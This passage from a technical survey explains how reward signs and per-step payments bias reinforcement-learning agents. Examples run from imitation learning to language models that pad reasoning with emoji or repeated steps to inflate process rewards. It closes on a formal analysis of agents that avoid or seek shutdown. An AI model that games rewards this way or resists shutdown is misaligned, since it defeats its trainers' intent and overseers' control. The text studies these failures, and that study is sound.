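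Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and episode endings from the agent, so it experienced a single continuous episode. They said they did this because a robot whose episode stops when it falls can learn that falling matters without any human feedback, but the change also makes the unknown offset harmless.

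Their agents still learned, and with 700 comparisons they nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in the robot tasks. In Ant, human feedback worked much better than artificial feedback computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to asking people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which helped more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright.

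### Rewards from a classifier

Wang's imitation experiments use adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not the agent. The discriminator and the agent train in alternation. The agent gets a higher reward when D is higher, so it learns behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

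Researchers use three main formulas to turn D into a reward:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Never negative |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Never positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step. The first formula then gives a survival bonus of 0.69 and the second a living penalty of 0.69. Near D = 0.5, both rewards rise by about 0.02 when D rises by 0.01, so they differ by a nearly constant 1.39.

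Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how the positive formula can prevent an agent from finishing. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. The agent can instead alternate for ever between a wrong move and an expert move, which earns

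γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50R.

An agent can get a higher return than the expert by looping, even when the discriminator has been trained on the loop. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each route, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The last move gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10, and the move back gets a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent's route has a return of 2.44 and the expert's has 1.78.

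The reward for the last move grows slowly with the number of loops. If the agent loops n times before finishing, the best discriminator gives that move a reward of log(n + 2), which is only 4.6 for 100 loops, while looping for ever from state 2 is worth about 34.

The negative formula has the opposite problem. An agent that perfectly imitates a 20-step route receives −0.69 on each step, or −13.9 in total without discounting. If a bad ending is one step away and the discriminator gives that step a 1% chance of being the expert's, an agent that takes it receives log 0.01 = −4.6 and the episode ends. Failing has the higher return, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the move as a mistake.

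### A learned reward for the time after the end

Both biases depend on a value of zero after the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let the discriminator set that value too. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic or DAC, adds the final loop, or absorbing state, to the recorded episodes of both the expert and the agent. An extra input tells the discriminator whether a state is absorbing. The discriminator then scores the absorbing state like any other, so the return from the last step is

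r(last step) + γr(absorbing)/(1 − γ)

If the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, the agent receives the same reward before and after the episode ends, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, as in an endless task. If the expert reaches the goal quickly while the agent wanders, most of the absorbing states in the data are the expert's, so the discriminator gives them a high reward and the agent has an incentive to finish. If the expert stays upright while the agent keeps falling, most of the absorbing states are the agent's, so they get a low reward.

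Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People had supplied 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. With the positive formula and no absorbing-state reward, the agent failed completely, whereas DAC quickly learned both tasks. DAC as published also uses the third formula, so the absorbing-state reward may not explain the whole difference.

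DAC sends all episode endings to the same absorbing state, so a learned reward of 0.1 there adds 9.9 to the return at γ = 0.99, whether the agent has reached the goal or failed. Jena and colleagues argue that the agent may then stop distinguishing between good and bad endings. They tested this in five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode early. In GoToDoor, the agent must open the red door, but opening any of four doors ends the episode. In RedBlueDoors, it must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, both the goal and lava end the episode. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

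| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no learned reward | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive formula, episodes always ran to the time limit. DAC did worst in GoToDoor, where its 26% is about what an agent would get by choosing a door at random. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which learns only from fresh experience, while the original also reuses old experience. They found that it learned slowly, so some of its failures may be due to unfinished training.

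### Do neutral rewards solve the problem?

Jena and colleagues conclude that the third formula, which they call neutral, overcomes both biases. Their argument uses an ideal discriminator that gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R, while alternating between wrong and expert moves earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

The agent now loses reward by looping. It also loses reward by ending the episode early with a wrong move, because it receives −R for that move instead of R.

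The argument against looping assumes that a wrong move undoes no more than one expert move. Suppose instead that a wrong move sends the agent back three squares, so it can repeat three expert moves. Each loop then contains three rewards of R and one of −R. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 49R, so survival bias returns.

The argument about ending early has a different limitation, which is that it compares the expert's route with one that copies the expert until the last step, and an untrained agent can't copy the expert. Under neutral rewards, an untrained agent faces something close to the constant penalty described earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported that agents commonly ended episodes early because of this penalty, and that neutral rewards still needed a learned absorbing-state reward.

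The penalty isn't limited to the start of training. If the discriminator is as accurate as possible and sees equal amounts of expert and agent data, the neutral reward for a step is log(e/a), where e and a are the frequencies with which the expert and the agent take that step. Suppose the expert makes a good move 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. The agent's average reward is then:

| Agent's share of good moves | Reward for a good move | Reward for a bad move | Average reward |
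|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.50 | −2.08 | −1.36 |
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| 80% | 0.12 | −0.69 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is negative until the agent matches the expert. An agent trained with neutral rewards therefore faces something like a living penalty that shrinks as it improves, provided it keeps its episodes going long enough to improve.

The zero point also depends on the ratio of expert to agent steps the designer uses to train the discriminator. With two expert steps for every agent step, the optimal D rises and the neutral reward for every step increases by log 2, or about 0.69, which adds a survival bonus.

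Neutral rewards failed in Wang's tests on the walking robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, which is the main evidence against the claim that such rewards solve the problem. The grid tasks were probably easier because the expert needed only about 10 steps, so the agent could avoid fewer penalties by failing. An untrained walker can fall after a few dozen steps in an episode that could last 1,000.

Wang also tried formulas that show how much the size of a positive reward matters. The table compares D with e^D, which is always at least 1. Table values near 1 again indicate successful imitation.

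| Simulated task | Can the episode end early? | Reward D (0 to 1) | Reward e^D (1 to 2.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.106 | −0.008 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.007 | 0.562 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.080 | 0.243 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.099 | 1.107 |
| Reacher | No | 0.924 | 0.913 |

The larger reward did harm only where episodes could end early. Wang suggests that early learning suffers when even the least expert-like step earns a reward of at least 1. The two formulas also differ slightly in shape, but this made no difference in HalfCheetah or Reacher. A positive reward therefore isn't a general solution for walking robots either, since its constant can be too large.

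### Benchmark scores that a bias inflates

When a bias happens to suit the task, an agent can score well without learning much from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this in Hopper by replacing the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent received a reward of 0.69 on every step and no information about the expert. Its return still reached about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and better than that of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode also earns about 1,000.

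In Jena and colleagues' table, an agent trained with the constant penalty achieved 100% success in the Empty task without demonstrations. A perfect score in that task therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has learned from an expert.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, designed two tests to expose such biases. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a time limit, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should end the episode at once. The learning algorithm doesn't see these rewards and has to learn from demonstrations by an optimal expert. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does perfectly on EarlyTerm+ and as badly as possible on EarlyTerm−.

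Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks, 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing on only one task would have made some implementations look excellent and others useless, although all three were supposed to be the same algorithm.

Researchers can check for this kind of inflation by training one agent on a constant positive reward and another on a constant negative reward, then comparing their scores with the full method's. They can also make all episodes the same length, as the `imitation` library recommends.

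### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, can produce good scores even when the rewards are completely wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table gives results for one algorithm, ATAC, on three Hopper datasets, each averaged over 10 training runs. An expert scores about 100, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps. The medium data come from a moderately skilled policy, the random data from random actions, and the medium-replay data from many different policies.

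| Training | Medium: score | Medium: steps | Random: score | Random: steps | Medium-replay: score | Medium-replay: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded data) | 44.3 | 457 | 1.2 | 22 | 15.0 | 197 |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 3.6 | 93 | 26.7 | 345 |
| True reward | 84.8 | 808 | 5.6 | 79 | 101.5 | 1,000 |
| True reward, falls removed | 88.1 | 840 | 18.8 | 567 | 99.4 | 1,000 |
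| Zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 22.6 | 714 | 65.7 | 905 |
| Random reward | 92.3 | 999 | 18.4 | 553 | 77.2 | 909 |
| Negated reward | 91.5 | 998 | 30.5 | 959 | 48.1 | 910 |

The negated reward gave the most surprising result. On the medium data, the Hopper robot stayed up for nearly the whole episode, even though negating its true reward turns the survival bonus of 1 into a living penalty, which should encourage it to fall at once.

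Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and limited data. Many offline algorithms assign low values to anything missing from the data. ATAC, for example, can assign a value as low as −2/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99 that is −200, whereas receiving the worst reward at every step forever would give a return of −100. The agent therefore avoids any action that could eventually take it outside the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that, if the algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic, it keeps the agent within the data in the long run, whatever the rewards are.

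Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data contain good behaviour. When a robot falls, its recording stops, so the long recordings show how to stay up. In the medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. These recordings show forward hopping, so a robot that keeps following them has to hop forward. The random data contain little skilled movement, and the best score there, 30.5, is about what a Hopper would earn by standing still.

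When preparing the data for the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps on which the robot fell. If those steps had stayed in, the data would have included an ending followed by zeros, and the agent could have stayed within the data by falling. Without them, nothing in the data follows a fall, so the pessimistic algorithm treats the time after a fall as terrible instead of worth zero.

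This also makes the comparison with the true reward less striking. On the random data, removing the falls raised the true reward's score from 5.6 to 18.8, about the same as the random reward's score, so much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage there must come from removing the falls. Li and colleagues also chose the algorithms' settings separately for each dataset and reward by measuring true performance, which gave the agents with wrong rewards some indirect help from the true reward.

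The effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. On the medium-replay data, which contains many ways to stay up, training with the true reward worked much better than training with the wrong ones. HalfCheetah's recordings are all 1,000 steps long, so a recording's length is unrelated to its quality. On the random HalfCheetah data, the algorithm CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward but only 1.0, −1.4 and −5.4 with zero, random and negated rewards. With the wrong rewards on the medium Walker2d data, CQL also failed, but ATAC kept the robot up for nearly the whole episode.

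Li and colleagues found a similar effect in tasks where a robot arm has to reach a goal. They recorded each success as a permanent end state, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. The random and negated rewards were never negative, so the long failures earned more under them than the successes did. ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, still generally succeeded at least as often as behavioural cloning, because a policy could stay within the data indefinitely only by succeeding.

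Researchers who compare offline algorithms may therefore be measuring pessimism instead of the ability to learn from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards, then dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst result. With 100 as the best score, this ratio is about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.9 for medium-replay, so a high score on the medium data is much weaker evidence of how well an algorithm uses rewards. They also warn that data can favour behaviour the designer doesn't want, and that even the correct reward may not overcome this.

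## Per-step payments in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to solve mathematics problems. Each response is an episode. A step is either a token, which is a word or part of a word, or a longer unit such as one stage of the reasoning. The model can end the response by choosing a special token, so it controls the episode length up to a limit the developer sets. Developers usually apply no discounting, so a constant c on every step adds cT to the return of a response with T steps.

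Adding a constant to a score given once per response is harmless, but adding it to every step's score acts as a survival bonus when the step scores are summed. Adding 1 per step raises the total by 3 for a three-step answer and by 10 for a ten-step answer.

### Positive scores for every step

A process reward model takes a question and a partial solution and estimates whether the latest step is correct, often as a score between 0 and 1. Such models work well for choosing the best of several finished solutions, which developers typically rank by their lowest step score. Summing the scores during training is riskier because any step that scores above 0 raises the return, and a correct but pointless step can add as much as the step that solves the problem.

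*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) describes training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the process score of each step. Six extra steps with scores of 0.93 therefore added more reward than a correct final answer. During training, the responses grew much longer and had many more steps.

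One response, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, opened with vague steps such as understanding the pattern and establishing a formula, which the process reward model scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The steps that followed contained only a single word or an emoji. They scored just 0.12 to 0.20, but each still increased the return, because the reward after a response ends is 0. The total return was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

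On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model's accuracy fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the data. Training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the sum from growing with the number of steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

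reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives 0 and an emoji that scores 0.20 receives −0.70, so the sum of the step rewards can never exceed zero. If 0.9 were subtracted without the cap, a step that scores 0.98 would still receive 0.08, and a hundred copies of it would receive 8. A drawback of the cap is that steps scoring 0.91 and 0.99 both receive 0. The model also has a reason to leave out a necessary step that the process reward model rates poorly, although the reward of 5 for a correct answer will usually outweigh the penalty.

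The second method, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If a four-step solution has scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.70, the process rewards are

0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15

0.95

0

They add up to 0.90, the score of the first step. The scores in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so adding a hundred more steps would still leave the total at 0.90. The return is 0.80 from the second step onward and 0.95 from the third. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps.

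Delta still leaves a small incentive to continue. A step that ends the response gets credit only for the final answer, while any other step also gets credit for its own score, which may be close to 1. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because clipped scores are at most 0. The table compares the methods on MATH. In the middle column, the model always chose the most likely token, and in the last column it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

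| Reward in training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus process scores, after 1 pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus standardized process scores, after 5 passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

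Both methods prevented the collapse, but process scores then added little to what the model learned from correct answers alone. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, combining Clip and Delta raised accuracy on MATH under random sampling by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points compared with learning from correct answers alone.

Even with a penalty for each step, which seems a simpler remedy, a padded solution can have a higher return than the original. Gao and colleagues found this when they padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of its last sentence. They describe the penalty as constant, although their printed formula multiplies it by the step number. A constant penalty removes the incentive to repeat a step only if it exceeds that step's score. For a step that scores 0.93, a penalty that large would also make the reward for almost every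 honest step negative.

Dividing the sum by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can raise the resulting average by repeating its best step. Three steps with scores of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.80 average 0.86. Adding seven more copies of the first step raises the average to 0.94.

### Judging a response by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) based their method, PURE, on how developers use process scores to choose between finished answers. PURE replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0.

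The table applies both rules to one of their training examples, a response with a wrong answer. In this case the process scores could be negative. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
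| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, even correct ones such as step 4. A model trained this way learned to write plans without doing any calculations. With the minimum, training discourages everything that led up to the worst mistake.

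The minimum also limits the return to the range of a single score, however many steps the response has. To use it in existing software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

new reward = score × e^(−score/τ) / (sum of e^(−score/τ) over all steps)

The new rewards are then summed as usual. As τ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight. At τ = 0.1, the paper's setting, the new rewards in the example add up to −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

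The experiments trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead of the sum, the same model reached 49.3% with no correct answers supplied in training, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded only for correct answers.

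These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect what happened later in training. At update 270, the model trained on process scores alone began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or no reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so the high score it gives a polite opening can't take into account that nothing follows.

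Replacing the sum of the step scores with their minimum removes the reward for extra steps, but it may encourage the model to stop early, since another step can lower the return but never raise it. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a bad score, a 5-step solution has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-step solution has a 64% chance.

Adding a reward for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems largely prevented the problem and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by about 0.6 points. The two other models also scored 2 to 4 points higher with both rewards than with either alone.

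### A baseline that charged for steps

Cheng and colleagues also created a living penalty by accident. Training algorithms of this kind compare a response with others to the same question. They subtract a baseline, representing typical performance, from its reward and make the response more likely if the result is positive. In one version, the baseline was the average reward per step in the other responses, and the program subtracted it at every step.

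Suppose the other responses average 0.1 per step, and two responses each have process rewards that total 0.6. Subtracting the average at every step leaves a six-step response with 0 and a one-step response with 0.5. The program recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one very long step. The process reward model could then no longer check the solution step by step.

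Naik and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing not to apply reward centering to episodes. If the average reward had been negative, subtracting it would have rewarded the model for extra steps instead.

Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting one baseline from the return at each token instead of from every step's reward, so the subtraction doesn't accumulate. They calculated the baseline by adding up the returns at all tokens in the other responses and dividing by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, rather than by each response's actual length.

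### Step rewards that are never positive

Another approach is to define process rewards so that adding steps can't increase their total. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h, the probability that a step makes a correct final answer impossible, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never positive. The product of 1 − h over all steps is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, so the rewards sum to the logarithm of that probability.

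If every step has a 2% risk of going wrong, each receives a penalty of about 0.02. The penalties for five steps add up to 0.10, which corresponds to a 90% chance of success, and those for 100 steps add up to 2.02, or a 13% chance. Repetition can't raise the return unless it also makes the other steps look safer. This reward is derived from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the probability of success so far as the potential. The potential isn't set to zero at the end, so the rewards don't cancel out, and the language model learns to maximize their sum.

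Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), with an ordinary process reward model (PRM) and with PQM, which learns to rank steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems. Under PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and responses became long and repetitive. In one example, the model started a correct solution to a question about an arithmetic sequence, then repeated phrases about "the first 9 terms" until it produced only fragments of words. Under CRM, the reward and accuracy remained stable.

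| Reward in training | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% | 36.6% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Correct answers only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 43.7% |

CRM differs from PRM in both what it estimates and the sign of its rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the reward for extra steps. When rewards are never positive, an empty response can also get the highest possible total, 0. That risk depends on how well the reward model recognizes a response that stops without an answer.

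### Paying for points instead of steps

A reward given only once per response can still encourage longer responses if the score rises with the number of items in the response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and explain their faults. Part of the reward depended on how well the explanation matched a human-written critique.

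Researchers first rewarded the model using recall, the share of a person's criticisms that the model also made. An extra criticism can raise recall but can't lower it, and the model learned to list too many. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks got worse. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match the person's.

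Suppose the person made four points. A model that makes four points and matches two has a recall and an F1 score of 0.5. If it makes 12 points and matches three, its recall rises to 0.75, but its precision is 0.25 and its F1 score falls to 0.375.

In a small test with 49 examples, recall had been the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad ones, at 94% with the strongest judge. A measure that works well for judging existing responses can therefore be a bad reward, because it hasn't been tested on responses from a model trained to increase it.

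Even with F1, longer training led the model to repeat the same criticisms. The language model that calculated the score apparently gave credit for the repeats, so Wang and colleagues instructed it to check for repetition first.

### Charging for length

A reward for correct answers alone neither favours nor discourages long responses. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with process rewards doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in a correct answer and so earned the full reward of 1. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the program for detecting repetition missed.

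Developers therefore have reason to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token, which is a living penalty in the strict sense. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts d. If d = 0.0001, another 2,000 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.2, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If d = 0.001, they subtract 2, and the model does better to guess immediately. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, d has to be below about 0.00012 for a correct answer of maximum length to score higher than an immediate wrong one.

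This calculation assumes that the algorithm compares the rewards as they are. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, rescales them first. It generates several responses to each question and gives each one the advantage

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With a per-token penalty of d = 0.001, four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If d were ten times smaller, the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so the advantages would be the same.

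In general, if all the responses in a group would earn the same reward R₀ without the charge, a response of length L earns R₀ − dL. Subtracting the average removes R₀, and dividing by the standard deviation removes d:

A = −(L − average length) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

(Wang and colleagues print the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which would double the four advantages, but d cancels there too.)

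Since R₀ also disappears, four wrong answers of the same lengths get exactly the same advantages as four correct ones. The algorithm encourages the shortest wrong answer as strongly as the shortest correct one. Without a charge, a group of wrong answers would have no effect, because all its rewards would be equal. The size of the charge matters only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers:

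| Group and charge per token | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, 0.001 or 0.0001 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All wrong, 0.001 or 0.0001 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| First and last correct, 0.001 | +1.27 | −0.88 | −1.07 | +0.68 |
| First and last correct, 0.0001 | +1.03 | −0.99 | −1.01 | +0.97 |

The responses in a group are often all correct or all incorrect when the question is very easy or very hard for the model. With eight responses per question, all eight are correct 43% of the time if the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and all eight are wrong equally often if that chance is 10%. When all eight are wrong, even a tiny per-step penalty trains the model to stop sooner, although it might need a longer attempt to answer correctly.

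To avoid this, the developer can apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that groups in which every answer is wrong get equal rewards and have no effect on training. To stop a small penalty from having a large effect on correct answers, the algorithm can skip the division by the standard deviation. For example, the method that Cheng and colleagues preferred only subtracts the average reward of the other responses. The four correct answers then get +0.2, +0.07, −0.07 and −0.2 when d = 0.001, and a tenth of that when d = 0.0001. The developer can also exempt tokens up to a certain length, so that training doesn't push the model to shorten answers that are already brief.

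Some training runs penalize length unintentionally. Gao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model assigns higher probabilities to its tokens than the original model does. The penalty adds up over the response, and its expected value at each token is never negative. If the log of the ratio between the two probabilities averages 0.01 per token, their coefficient of 0.1 reduces the reward for a 500-token response by 0.5, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. This penalty varies with how far the model has moved from the original at each token, but like a constant penalty, it reduces the reward more for longer responses.

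### Averaging over tokens

GRPO can also affect response length even without a per-step penalty. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the algorithm averages over the tokens in that response. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0025 if it has 400. As a result, training discourages each token less in longer wrong answers and encourages each token more in shorter correct ones.

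Averaging the loss over each response's tokens can make wrong answers longer over time, as a survival bonus might, but it changes only how strongly each response affects the update, not the response's reward. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are 0 and averaging has no effect, whereas a per-token penalty would still favour the shortest.

The remedies also differ. Dividing by a fixed number of tokens instead of the response's own length can remove the effect of averaging, which changing the reward can't do. Cheng and colleagues divide their baseline by the maximum length for a similar reason, and cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, another 2025 paper, as taking a similar approach.

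### Charges per tool call

When a language model works as an agent, it can search the web, run programs or ask for more information before it answers. Developers may penalize each tool call, or each turn of the interaction, to save time and money. The model can avoid further penalties by answering too early or giving up.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it makes 10 calls, and no chance if it stops after one. With a penalty of d per call, making all 10 calls has the higher expected reward only if 0.6 − 10d > −d, so d must be below 0.067. If the chance of success is only 20%, d must be below 0.022. A less skilled agent therefore needs a smaller penalty to keep trying, as with the wolf that ran into rocks.

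With GRPO, making the per-call penalty smaller may not stop the agent from learning to quit early. If four attempts all fail after 1, 4, 7 and 10 calls, the one that quit after a single call gets an advantage of +1.34, whatever the size of the penalty. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts at a task in 66% of cases, and each of those cases reinforces quitting sooner. Occasional successes counteract this, because a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65 when the penalty is small. Whether the agent learns to persist therefore depends on how often it succeeds and how many more calls its successful attempts take.

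Applying a per-step penalty only to successful attempts removes the incentive to quit, as it does for wrong answers. Bench2Robust takes roughly this approach, reducing reward for extra steps only when an attempt succeeds.

The developer also has to choose what to penalize. An agent penalized for each tool call could combine several searches into one long program, much as the robots in *CaPtain* packed more movements into each request. If the developer's concern is computing time, penalizing time means the agent benefits from combining calls only when that saves time.

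## Agents that avoid or seek shutdown

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies what an ideal agent would do if the end were permanent, unlike a language model that ends one response early to make fewer tool calls and soon starts another. The agent avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative, just as a maze robot under a living penalty heads for the exit. Several proposals for AI systems that people can switch off start from results like this one.

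### Death as missing probability

AIXI is an ideal agent, a mathematical model that no computer could run. At every step, it receives a percept made up of an observation and a reward. It assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as percepts arrive. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

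Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. For example, an environment with two possible percepts might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

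Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. The agent's policy chooses an action based on a history that ends in a percept, so the agent can't act again without a new percept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats death as one interpretation of the missing probability and considers other utility functions for AIXI.

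Theorem 5 shows that every policy has the same value under this kind of death as under a more familiar one. In the more familiar version, the environment's missing probability is assigned to a special death percept, which gives a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. The proof splits the expected return into futures with and without death. Futures without death have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. The new environment also contains futures with death, but each step after death adds nothing to the expected return because its reward is 0.

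An agent that uses semimeasures assigns death a value of 0, the same value as Sutton and Barto's absorbing state, even though its designers never specify that value.

### How the sign of the rewards decides

The next two theorems concern AIμ, an agent that works like AIXI but already knows the true environment. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action always has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

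Theorem 7 covers bounded, nonnegative rewards. With these rewards, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Death has a value of 0, and by assumption some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative.

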